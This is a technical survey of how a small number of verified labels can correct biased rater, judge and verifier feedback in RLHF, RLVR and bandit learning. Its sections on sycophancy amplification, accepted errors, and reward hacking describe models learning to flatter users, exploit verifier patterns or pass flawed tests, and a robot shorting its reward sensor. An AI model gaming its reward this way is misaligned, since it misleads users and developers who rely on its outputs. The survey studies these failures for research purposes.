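# Correcting biased feedback with a small number of verified labels

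## Plentiful biased feedback and rare true labels

Machine learning systems often learn from judgements of their own output. A developer who trains a chatbot can ask paid raters which of two answers is better, have a second language model score the answers, or run a program that marks each one right or wrong. This *proxy feedback* costs little, so the developer can collect it on every answer. Establishing the truth costs more because it can take an expert's time. A physician may need an hour to decide whether a piece of medical advice is sound, and no developer will pay for a million such reviews.

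The learner has a rating for every answer but a true label for only a few. Random errors in the ratings do little harm because they cancel out. But if most raters make the same error, the learner picks it up, and more ratings from the same raters only reinforce it. Researchers in statistics, learning theory and AI safety have studied how far a small number of true labels can correct these shared errors, and how many labels are needed.

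A *check* finds the truth about one answer and returns it as a *verified label*. Papers also call a check an audit, a verification or a trusted query. The *check rate* p is the probability that a given answer gets a check, and the *check budget* is the total number of checks the learner may use. At p = 0.01, a learner that gives 10,000 answers should get about 100 checks.

Most of the theory assumes that verified labels are correct, which limits the kinds of checks that can supply them. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people without specialist knowledge researched a language model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Even a careful check by a non-expert can therefore produce more proxy feedback instead of a verified label.

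### Bias and noise

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, write the score that rater m gives to action a in situation x as

$$y_m = R^*(x,a) + \beta_m(x,a) + \eta_m$$

Here R* is the true reward. The term β is the rater's *bias*, which stays the same each time the same situation and action come up. The term η is *noise*, which varies randomly around zero.

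Averaging the scores of M independent raters shrinks the random error in proportion to 1/√M but leaves the average bias unchanged. Suppose the noise in each rater's score has a standard deviation of 1 and every rater adds 0.3 to flattering answers. The average score for a flattering answer then has a random error of about 0.1 with a hundred raters and 0.01 with ten thousand, but in both cases it is centred on a value 0.3 too high.

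Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to raters who work under strain. Moods that vary at random average out over many labels, but working conditions that push most raters in the same direction bias the total, even if no rater influences another. They offer this as a hypothesis, without new data, though the statistical point does not depend on whether the strain is real.

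Because β depends on x, a rater's reliability varies from question to question. The same person may be accurate about arithmetic and lean towards the popular view in politics. The *reliable fraction* α is therefore the share of sources that report the truth, perhaps with noise, on the questions at issue. When more than half of the sources err in the same direction on those questions, they form a *biased majority*.

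### Why more votes do not help

Take a yes-or-no question and an odd number n of raters who vote independently, each wrong with probability q. The majority is wrong when more than half of them are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

| Number of raters | Chance the majority is wrong, q = 0.3 | Chance the majority is wrong, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
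| 11 | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| 101 | 0.0013% | 99.9987% |

The middle column illustrates the Condorcet jury theorem. As Kohli (2026) summarises it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, when independent voters are each better than chance, their majority becomes nearly certain to be right as the panel grows. The last column shows that when the voters are each worse than chance, their majority becomes nearly certain to be wrong.

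The 0.7 applies to a single question, so a rater can still look excellent overall. A rater who is right 99% of the time on nineteen of twenty questions, and 30% of the time on the twentieth, has an average accuracy of about 96%. A developer who knows only the average would see no reason to worry.

Real raters are not independent either, and this makes volume worth less still. Kohli gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 items on which they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts that into an effective number of independent votes, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. On 51 of the items all nine models were wrong, where independent voting would predict fewer than one such item. (The answer key was itself the majority vote of 100 people, so a few of the 51 may be disputes about the key.)

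Using better judges may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested leading models from three companies as judges of paired answers. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

### Training on human preferences

The standard way to train a chatbot on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fine-tunes a model on good example answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to give each answer y a score r(y). The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. The score gap between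 two answers therefore determines the share of votes each would get. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

Raters' tastes enter at the comparison stage, and the last stage can magnify them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the ideal result of that last stage, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(βr) and rescaled. Here r is the answer's score, and β is how strongly training favors higher scores, not the bias term above. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The score gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often gives the agreeable one 70% of the time at β = 1 and 98.6% of the time at β = 5. Collecting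 more comparisons would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not shrink the gap.

There is decent evidence that people reward agreement. In both experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic assistant's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic assistant's. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with an "objective" persona scored lower than the baseline assistant on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

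Raters' taste for sycophancy has limits, however. In that study, the baseline had the highest averages, above both sycophantic personas. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that answers seemed warmest at a moderate level of validation and, in most conditions, less warm when they became flattering. Raters seem to penalize blunt correction more consistently than they reward flattery, and that is enough to do harm when a learner has to correct false beliefs.

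A similar problem arose in April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Judges and length

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language model judges, and the bias people most often attribute to these judges is a preference for long answers. Length is not a fault in itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sensibly tests whether extra words change the score when the answer's correctness stays fixed.

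Earlier work fairly consistently finds length bias in feedback. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which length confounds human preferences and RLHF turns a slight skew in the data into a large one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges both departed substantially from human preferences on length and vagueness.

Newer judges favour longer answers less consistently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some model families favoured padded answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed almost no length bias on one benchmark with one scoring rubric. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) padded the better of two answers. All five of their 2026 language-model judges turned against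 the padded answer more often than chance would explain, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding.

Any claim that judges reward length should therefore specify the model and date, because in some models the bias has reversed rather than disappeared. Other biases remain. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, though the rewriting may also have made the answer less clear. A developer cannot subtract a standard correction for length or tone, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the judge. Measuring the error requires some answers whose true quality the developer knows.

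### Training on an automatic verifier

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program, rather than raters, marks the model's answers. In the usual loop, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe in *Checking the Checkers*, the model writes a group of answers to one problem. The verifier compares each final answer with a key or runs the code against tests, and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, each of them gets about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, and the model shifts towards the answers with positive values. An *accepted error*, meaning a wrong answer that the proxy feedback rewards, gets the same +1.73 as a correct one.

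A verifier can err by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give each kind of mistake its own rate. Call the rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. If the mistakes fall at random, the average reward of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the gap J is 0.7, and the theory predicts that the model learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If every verdict is wrong with probability 0.7, J is −0.4 and training drives the model away from correct answers. The last column of the voting table covers the same case in a different setting.

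Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than this formula suggests, because the model can learn to produce the pattern. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, randomly flipping the reward on 40% of questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics test only from about 76% to 72%. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" lowered the success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. The contrast is very large, but the comparison is not clean, because the tasks differ and at least one other model collapsed with 30% random flips.

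Such patterns arise naturally when a verifier examines only part of an answer. A test suite, for example, checks code only on certain inputs. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker could find a patch that was known to be wrong but passed all the tests. On a logic benchmark whose verifier checked only the predicted labels, models learned to list the labels instead of working out the rule behind them. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

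### Bandit problems

Much of the theory uses a simpler model of learning, the *bandit problem*, named for a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each of T rounds, the learner sees a situation, chooses one of several actions, and gets feedback on that action only. It therefore has to sometimes try actions that look inferior, in case they are better than they look.

In Ghasemi and Crowley's version a panel of raters scores the chosen action in every round, and with probability p a check tells the learner whether that action was really good. The measure of success is *true regret*, the reward lost by the true standard compared with always choosing the best action:

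$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \max_a R^*(x_t,a) - R^*(x_t,a_t) \right]$$

Suppose an honest answer is worth 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, but the raters score the flattering one at 0.95. A learner that relies on their scores settles on flattery and loses 0.3 per round. After 10,000 rounds its true regret is about 3,000, though the raters' scores show almost no regret. True regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, because the learner never stops making the mistake. A good algorithm keeps the growth slower, often in proportion to √T, so the average loss per round falls towards zero.

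Regret counts every loss during learning. Much of learning theory instead uses *error*, the share of cases the learner gets wrong after training. A learner with a low final error can still have a large regret because of the losses it incurred while learning which sources to trust.

### What a check can do

One use of verified labels is to find out which raters to trust. Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm compares each verified label with every rater's answer in that round, so one label is enough to check all the raters. The learner then gives more weight, in similar situations, to the raters who were right, including in rounds without a verified label. This helps only if at least one rater is reliable. Reweighting could not have corrected the 51 unanimous mistakes that Kohli's nine models made.

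Developers can correct an estimate or a training signal even when its source is unreliable. Suppose a judge passes 90% of a model's answers. The developer checks 100 answers at random, of which the judge passed 90, and finds that 25 of those 90 were wrong and that the 10 it failed were also wrong. The estimate of the model's accuracy drops from 90% to about 65%, and the developer doesn't need to know why the judge is lenient. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) does something similar during training, where the verifier's own verdicts cannot in general reveal the wrong answers it accepts. The paper uses audits to build a correction to the reward. This correction makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely, as long as it outweighs the faulty verifier's effect on training.

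Checks can also deter bad feedback, because a rater who may be audited has a reason to take care. That effect depends on incentives as well as on the information a check returns.

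## Why biased feedback cannot reveal its own error

Checking labels is expensive, so a developer would rather find the raters' errors in the ratings themselves, for instance by looking for raters who disagree with the rest. This can work for random errors, but a bias that the raters share may leave no trace in the ratings. Raters who are wrong about the facts can give exactly the ratings that accurate raters would give if the facts were different.

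### Two worlds with the same ratings

Suppose a chatbot keeps getting the same kind of medical question and can give answer A or B. The raters score A at 0.35 on average and B at 0.65. In world B, the raters are right and B is the better answer. In world A, the raters share a misconception, and the true values are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. The ratings have the same distribution in both worlds, but the better answer differs.

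Now take any learning method that sees only the ratings. Before the first rating arrives, it chooses A with some probability, which cannot depend on the world. Whichever answer it gives, the rating that comes back has the same distribution in both worlds, so its second choice cannot depend on the world either, and the same goes for every later round. Let q be the probability that it chooses A in a given round, and let Δ be the gap in true reward (here 0.3). The expected loss in that round is (1 − q)Δ in world A and qΔ in world B. These add up to Δ whatever q is. In at least one of the worlds, then, the learner loses an average of at least Δ/2 per disputed round. If a share μ of the T rounds is disputed,

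$$\max(\text{regret in world A},\ \text{regret in world B}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\,\mu\,T$$

If Δ = 0.3 and one in ten of 10,000 rounds is disputed, the bound is 150. A learner that follows the raters loses nothing in world B and 300 in world A. A learner that tosses a coin loses 150 on average in both, and no method can guarantee less.

A developer may have good reason to think world B, where the raters are right, is more likely, and will then follow the raters. But the ratings cannot strengthen that belief, because every rating is equally probable in both worlds. Someone who starts out 20% confident that the raters share this misconception should still be 20% confident after a million ratings. One verified label on a disputed question would show whether they share it.

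### Hiding an honest minority

In this example every panel member makes the same error. Real panels usually include some people who know better, but Ghasemi and Crowley claim in their Theorem 1 that their dissent need not reveal the error. They state that for any honest fraction α below one half, there are two worlds with identical feedback and different best actions, so a learner without checks has a true regret of at least ¼ΔμT in one of them.

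The conclusion is correct, but the printed proof does not establish it. In the proof, honest raters report the truth, and all the others give A a low score and B a high score in both worlds. If three raters on a panel of ten are honest and the values are those used above, then in world A the three honest raters score A around 0.65 and the other seven score it around 0.35. In world B, all ten score A around 0.35. A learner can therefore tell the worlds apart by checking whether the raters disagree. The proof relies on a symmetry in which both the truth and the biased scores flip between worlds, but it defines the biased scores as fixed.

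A later step in the proof has a separate problem. It treats the identity of the honest raters as random and concludes that because each rater's individual score distribution matches, the panel's joint distribution must match too. This doesn't follow, because two raters who always agree can have the same individual score distributions as two who always disagree. The honest raters also stay the same from round to round, so a learner can average each rater's scores and see which raters' averages differ.

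Letting the biased raters reverse the truth in both worlds does not fix this. The panel would then split three against seven each time, and a learner that knew the honest raters were outnumbered could follow the smaller group. The construction needs another minority, as large as the honest one, that reports the mirror image of the truth. The remaining raters give the same scores in both worlds. For the panel of ten:

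| Raters | Score for A | Score for B | Role in world A | Role in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Honest | Mirror image |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Mirror image | Honest |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Approve of everything | Approve of everything |

Every rater gives the same scores in both worlds, even though two groups swap which one is honest. The feedback therefore cannot show which group is honest, and the argument from the previous section of the example applies to every learner. The four who approve of everything must be wrong in both worlds, since otherwise one world would contain more than three honest raters. All ten may be perfectly accurate on other kinds of question, so a good record there would not identify the honest three.

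This repair works for any α up to one half, because the panel must hold two groups of that size. It also doubles the loss in the theorem, to ½ΔμT. The printed proof evaluates ½[(1 − q) + q]Δ as ¼Δ, but the bracket equals 1, so the correct value is ½Δ.

The theorem extends a narrower result that Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) had published a month earlier in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the highest-rated action is not the best one, as in the earlier flattery example. If a learner's regret *as measured by the ratings* grows no faster than about √T, then its true regret is at least TΔ minus a term of order √(T ln T). The two-worlds argument also applies to learners that distrust their raters, which this earlier result does not cover.

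The earlier paper also criticizes statistical methods for combining votes, such as Dawid–Skene, which estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement. For yes-or-no questions, reversing every true answer and replacing each rater's accuracy a with 1 − a leaves the model's fit to the votes unchanged. Users normally pick the solution in which most raters beat chance, but that is the assumption in doubt.

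Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation in the later paper shows how ordinary aggregation goes wrong. Of ten raters, two were honest, five scored every action near 1, and three told the truth in half of the situations and inverted it in the other half. The five constant scores cancel out of any comparison between actions, so where the three raters all invert, they outweigh the two honest ones, and the average favours the worse action by a tenth of the true gap. Replacing the average with the median, a standard defence against outliers, made the true regret worse. The simulation covers only particular ways of combining scores, and the case against all the others rests on the proof.

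### A complete training record is not enough

A developer who trains a model with RLVR sees much more than a panel's scores. The record of a run can include every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. Moya and colleagues asked whether this full record could expose accepted errors, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepted. They assumed that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that the developer has no other information about correctness.

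Two training runs can have the same verifier, prompts, starting model and random choices, and differ only in which accepted answers are really correct. No step of the training depends on that difference, so both runs produce the same record, update for update.

By Proposition 4.1, a monitor that uses only the record raises its alarm equally often whether all accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. If it raises the alarm 90% of the time when some are wrong, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time when all are correct.

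Under Proposition 4.2, a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong still cannot tell which. If an assignment of correctness has the model producing both correct answers and accepted errors, reversing the label of every accepted answer gives a second assignment that also contains errors and produces the same record. A monitor's guess about any accepted answer is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, so under one of them it errs with probability at least one half.

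Proposition 4.3 also rules out any guarantee that a developer can reduce the errors without identifying them. Suppose the model gives correct answers 40% of the time and accepted errors 20% of the time. In the reversed world, these rates are swapped. Any update that makes accepted errors rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other, so no rule based on the record can guarantee fewer errors without reducing correct answers. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier does not change this, even if the developer chooses each query based on earlier verdicts. Moya and colleagues therefore base their correction on audits.

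Moya and colleagues accept that the reversed world is often absurd. In arithmetic, it would require wrong sums to be right, and a monitor that reads the answers and can add will dismiss it immediately. The paper's propositions rule out a guarantee that holds under every assignment of correctness, but a particular monitor may still do well on a particular task. The arithmetic monitor relies on knowledge of addition that did not come from the verdicts, and it would have no such help on a problem that neither it nor the developer can solve.

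If the answers could be right or wrong in any combination, a verified label shows whether one answer is correct but provides no information about the others. A few labels can correct many answers only if the errors follow a pattern, such as a rater being wrong about a whole class of questions.

### Corrupted rewards

The idea is older than RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) studies an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each, which may be a distorted version of the true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

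Their Theorem 11 compares a world with its mirror image. If a state's true reward is R, on a scale from 0 to 1, its true reward in the mirrored world is 1 − R, and a distortion exactly undoes the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. Over t steps, the true rewards it collects in the two worlds add up to t, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. In the robot example, the robot cannot tell whether the reward for the shower is a malfunction, or whether the shower is excellent and the reward for baking cakes is the malfunction.

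Limiting the number of corrupt states does not always prevent large losses. In Theorem 16, Everitt and colleagues construct a case with ten uncertain states, at most two of them corrupt, where two natural agents can each lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1, forever. One agent maximizes the observed reward. The other is a Bayesian agent, which knows that rewards may be corrupt and maximizes its expected *true* reward. After exploring, each agent settles on a favourite state. The same observations are consistent with a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Corrupting just those two states would produce these observations, so neither agent can tell whether it is in that world.

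### An honest majority

All these arguments depend on both worlds being possible. An argument fails if a fact rules out one of the worlds, but that fact has to come from outside the feedback.

An honest majority is the most familiar example. If more than half of the raters are honest in each of two worlds, the two honest groups must share at least one member. That rater reports the truth in both worlds, so if the ratings are the same in both, the truth is too. This is why the repaired construction fails once more than half of the raters are honest.

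Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that can learn about a state without being in it. Suppose at most k of the places from which the agent can observe are corrupt. If more than 2k of them report on the same state, the majority report is correct. With k = 1, two reports are enough if they agree, and three are always enough. A single source that the designers have made safe is also enough. If either condition holds for every state, the agent can learn the true rewards in finite expected time. The safe source is effectively a check, and one of Everitt and colleagues' examples is an agent that occasionally receives a careful human evaluation.

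Under the majority assumption, we rely on knowing how many sources are wrong instead of checking their answers. That number has to hold on the disputed questions themselves, so high average accuracy across all questions does not establish it.

### Known structure of the bias

A developer who knows the size and direction of a bias can subtract it. Knowing only its maximum size also helps. If no score is off by more than ε, a learner that picks the highest-scoring action loses at most 2ε per round. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming bounded error but decided against it because all their examples violate that assumption, including the robot's shower, which gets the maximum score but may be worth nothing.

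*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) replaces the limit per score with a cap ω on each source's total deviation from the truth over K rounds. The cap allows large errors if they are rare, and small errors in every round. The paper's lower bound relies on small errors. Suppose raters compare each action with a fixed reference, and accurate raters would prefer the better action 55% of the time and the other action 50% of the time. If every source tosses a fair coin instead, it deviates by at most 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. A cap of 500 therefore permits feedback that contains no information, and the learner's regret must grow in proportion to ω. The cap limits this regret without eliminating it, and someone has to know that the cap holds.

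Knowing *where* the feedback is biased seems more useful, and in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) claims that it is sufficient. He considers two worlds that differ only on a set of hard questions, where raters favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. He argues that a learner with an oracle that flags the hard questions can collect votes on them and tell from the majority which world it is in.

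The argument fails as he sets it up. Suppose A is the better action in one world and B is the better action in the other, with ε = 0.1. In the first world, raters favour A 60% of the time. In the second, they favour B 40% of the time, so they again favour A 60% of the time. The votes are identical in both worlds. His majority test counts how often a vote favours the better action, which requires already knowing which action is better. The flag would be enough if the learner also knew that raters do worse than chance on flagged questions, because it could then reverse their votes. Without knowing whether raters do better or worse than chance, a developer can use the flag only to decide which questions to check.

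Everitt and colleagues also propose *quantilization*, in which the agent chooses at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of seeking the highest. The agent does reasonably well if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. The designer needs to know something about the proportions, but not which states are corrupt.

### Knowledge of the feedback channel

Feedback can be biased even when every rating is honest, because some users are more likely to give ratings than others. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on a deployed chatbot, where dissatisfied users click more often than satisfied ones. They wanted to estimate the share of all conversations that users found satisfactory.

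The problem has the same two-worlds form. Suppose 1,000 conversations bring 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Perhaps 80% of the conversations went well, 2% of satisfied users clicked, and 10% of dissatisfied users did. Or perhaps only 40% went well, and the click rates were 4% and 3.3%. Both stories give the same 16 and 20. There are three unknowns (the quality and two click rates) and only two counts. The missing piece is the ratio of the click rates:

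$$\frac{\text{satisfied}}{\text{dissatisfied}} = \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} \times \frac{\text{click rate of dissatisfied users}}{\text{click rate of satisfied users}}$$

If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to click, the odds of a conversation going well are (16/20) × 5 = 4, so 80% of conversations went well. If the developer wrongly believes the ratio is three, the estimate falls to about 71%.

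Morandi and Viswanathan supply this kind of knowledge as a prior, a rough initial belief about the click rates that varies by topic. They tested it on a public dataset of model answers, using GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating the clicks. As they raised the selection bias from 1:1 to 30:1, the plain average of the clicks differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. With the prior, the estimates were off by 4 to 13 points. Every variant with only a weak prior was off by 22 to 33 points, so most of the improvement came from the prior rather than the rest of the statistical method.

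The claim that an operator can read the required numbers off any feedback channel without true labels seems too optimistic. The raw ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on quality as well as on click rates. In the example it is 20/16, or 1.25, although dissatisfied users are five times as likely to click as satisfied users. An operator needs another source for the click rates, such as a survey of users who did not click. The method also treats each click as an honest report of satisfaction, so it would not correct for users who are satisfied by flattery.

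### The model's own leaning

A pretrained language model has learned a lot before it receives any feedback. Training it with a flawed verifier may still work if the model already gives the right answer more often than the wrong answer the verifier accepts. Weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a weaker model's labels, depends on a similar assumption.

Moya and colleagues give a small example that shows how the starting point matters. Take one prompt with three possible answers: one correct, one an accepted error and one that the verifier rejects. The model gives them with probabilities p_G, p_H and 1 − p, where p = p_G + p_H. If each answer has its own adjustable score, training on the verdicts changes the balance between the accepted answers at the rate

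$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

When the verifier rewards correct answers and accepted errors equally, training widens the lead of whichever starts out more common. A model that begins with 40% correct answers and 20% accepted errors therefore moves towards the truth. If the more common answer were the wrong one, the same training would move the model towards error.

In larger models, correctness may eventually fall even if correct answers initially outnumber accepted errors, because answers share parameters. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour accepted errors even more. In simulations with shared parameters, Moya and colleagues varied the fraction of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose along with the verifier's reward. At 30%, it rose for a while and then fell, even though most accepted answers were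 initially correct. At 50%, it fell throughout.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves some of that model's tendencies. Moya and colleagues show that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model (a measure of how far the answer probabilities have moved) is K, the probability of an accepted error can change by at most √(K/2). At K = 0.02 that is 10 percentage points, so a model that starts with 5% accepted errors cannot exceed 15%. However, the penalty does not reduce errors, and it would equally limit improvement.

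A developer can rely on the model's leaning only if they know that the model is mostly right on the questions the verifier gets wrong. That is often a safe assumption for arithmetic. It is much less safe where the training text and the raters share a misconception, since the model may have learned the same error.

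## How many checks it takes to find the reliable minority

One check on a disputed question is enough to show which group is honest in the last section's mirror-image panel, because the ratings fit two possible worlds and the verified label contradicts one of them. When the ratings fit more possibilities, the developer needs more checks.

Suppose a developer has k complete answer keys for a set of items and knows that exactly one is right. Each wrong key differs from the truth on at least a share γ of the items. The developer checks m random items and discards every key that a verified label contradicts. A given wrong key survives one check with probability at most 1 − γ, and all m checks with probability at most (1 − γ)^m. There are fewer than k wrong keys, so

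$$P(\text{some wrong key survives}) \;\le\; k(1-\gamma)^m$$

With ten keys and a 5% chance of failure allowed, the developer needs 24 checks if every wrong key errs on at least 20% of the items. If a wrong key may err on as few as 1%, the number rises to about 530.

| Number of keys | Checks needed, γ = 0.2 | Checks needed, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 368 |
| 10 | 24 | 528 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 986 |
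| 1,000,000 | 76 | 1,673 |

The number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys, so it depends much more on how rare the errors are. It does not depend on the number of items, so a developer with a million items needs no more checks than one with a thousand. This is important when checks are very expensive. *Refereed Learning* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, where finding the truth takes a physical experiment. Ideally, a small, fixed number of experiments would be enough to judge such a model.

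### Short lists from untrusted data

The developer still needs a source for the list of keys. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that the untrusted data can often supply it, even when most of the data are bad. The paper studies two related problems. In *list-decodable learning*, the learner returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. In *semi-verified learning*, the learner has a small set of verified points and a large dataset in which only an unknown share α of the points is genuine, and it must return a single answer.

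Suppose a learner has to estimate the average of the genuine measurements in a dataset, where a fifth are genuine and the rest could be anything. Fake measurements close to the genuine ones barely move the average, while those far away form separate clusters. A fake cluster can be mistaken for the genuine one only if it is about as large, and the dataset has room for only five clusters of that size, including the genuine one. The learner can't tell which cluster is genuine, but it can return the average of each.

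At most 1/α separate groups can each make up a share α of the data. Charikar and colleagues expect about log(k) verified points to be enough to choose among k candidates, which agrees with the formula above. If each wrong candidate errs on at least 20% of items, a list of five (α = 0.2) takes 21 checks and a list of a hundred (α = 0.01) takes 35. An honest share twenty times smaller therefore needs only two-thirds more checks.

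A smaller reliable share makes the best candidate less accurate. When the reliable share α is one half or less, Charikar and colleagues' method can estimate an average to within about σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data. That is about 2σ at α = 0.2 and 10σ at α = 0.01. Using the checks only to choose from the list does not reduce this error.

They also show how to use a semi-verified method to produce a list of candidates. If a method needs four verified points, a developer who has none could draw four random points from the untrusted data and treat them as verified. When a fifth of the data are genuine (α = 0.2), all four points are genuine with probability 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. After 2,000 such draws, there is a 96% chance that at least one set was entirely genuine, so running the method on each set gives 2,000 candidates that probably include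 a good one. A few checks can therefore be enough only when the untrusted data already narrow the possibilities to a limited list.

### Groups of raters

When the data are ratings, the developer can build the list by grouping raters who agree, as in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017). Suppose good raters are wrong on at most 1% of items and bad raters on at least 4%. Two good raters then disagree on at most 2% of items, while a good and a bad rater disagree on at least 3%. If the developer links every pair that disagrees on less than 2.5%, all the good raters end up in one group with no bad raters in it.

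Bad raters can also agree with one another and form a large group. Awasthi and colleagues assume that most raters are good, so they can pick the largest group without any checks. If the good raters are a minority, the developer has to check a few items to identify their group.

This method compares raters on the same items, which is impractical if each rater sees only a few items out of thousands. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) addresses that case. A manager wants to select the best items, say the top tenth, and each rater scores a random handful. A share α of the raters is reliable, meaning that their scores match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The other raters may collude.

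Two raters rarely score the same item, so the algorithm fills in the missing scores for everyone at once. It looks for a complete table of favourites that fits the observed scores and whose rows follow only a few distinct patterns. The reliable raters share one pattern because they agree on which items are best. The manager then scores some random items personally and keeps the group of αn raters whose favourites match those scores best.

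Let β be the share of items the manager wants to select and ε the permitted loss in their average quality. The manager has to score on the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}$$

items, however large the collection is. The error appears as ε² because the manager's own scores may be noisy. In the count of answer keys, one contradiction was enough to eliminate a key. With noisy scores, even the right group will sometimes disagree with the manager, so the manager has to compare rates of agreement, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many checks. Steinhardt and colleagues show that this is close to the best possible: when α is no larger than β, any method needs at least on the order of 1/(βε²) checks.

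The theorem shows that the number of checks the manager makes need not grow with the dataset, but that number can still be very large. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 6,200 checks, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. The theorem also requires each rater to give on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) scores, which is 12.5 million here. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this second number is probably not optimal. As they stand, these numbers are not a practical guide to how many checks or scores to collect.

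### How small the honest share can be

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, asked how small the honest share can become before the ratings stop being useful. In their model there are n yes-or-no items, and each reviewer judges a random set of r of them. A share α of the reviewers is good, and each of their answers is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. (Here p is a noise rate, not the check rate.) With enough reviewers and a fixed number of checks, a learner can recover nearly all the true answers as long as

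$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

If each reviewer judges ten items and good reviewers make no mistakes, the threshold share of good reviewers is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The other 99.9% can coordinate their answers however they like. The threshold rises quickly when good reviewers make mistakes, to about 1 in 357 if they are wrong 10% of the time and 1 in 29 if they are wrong 30% of the time.

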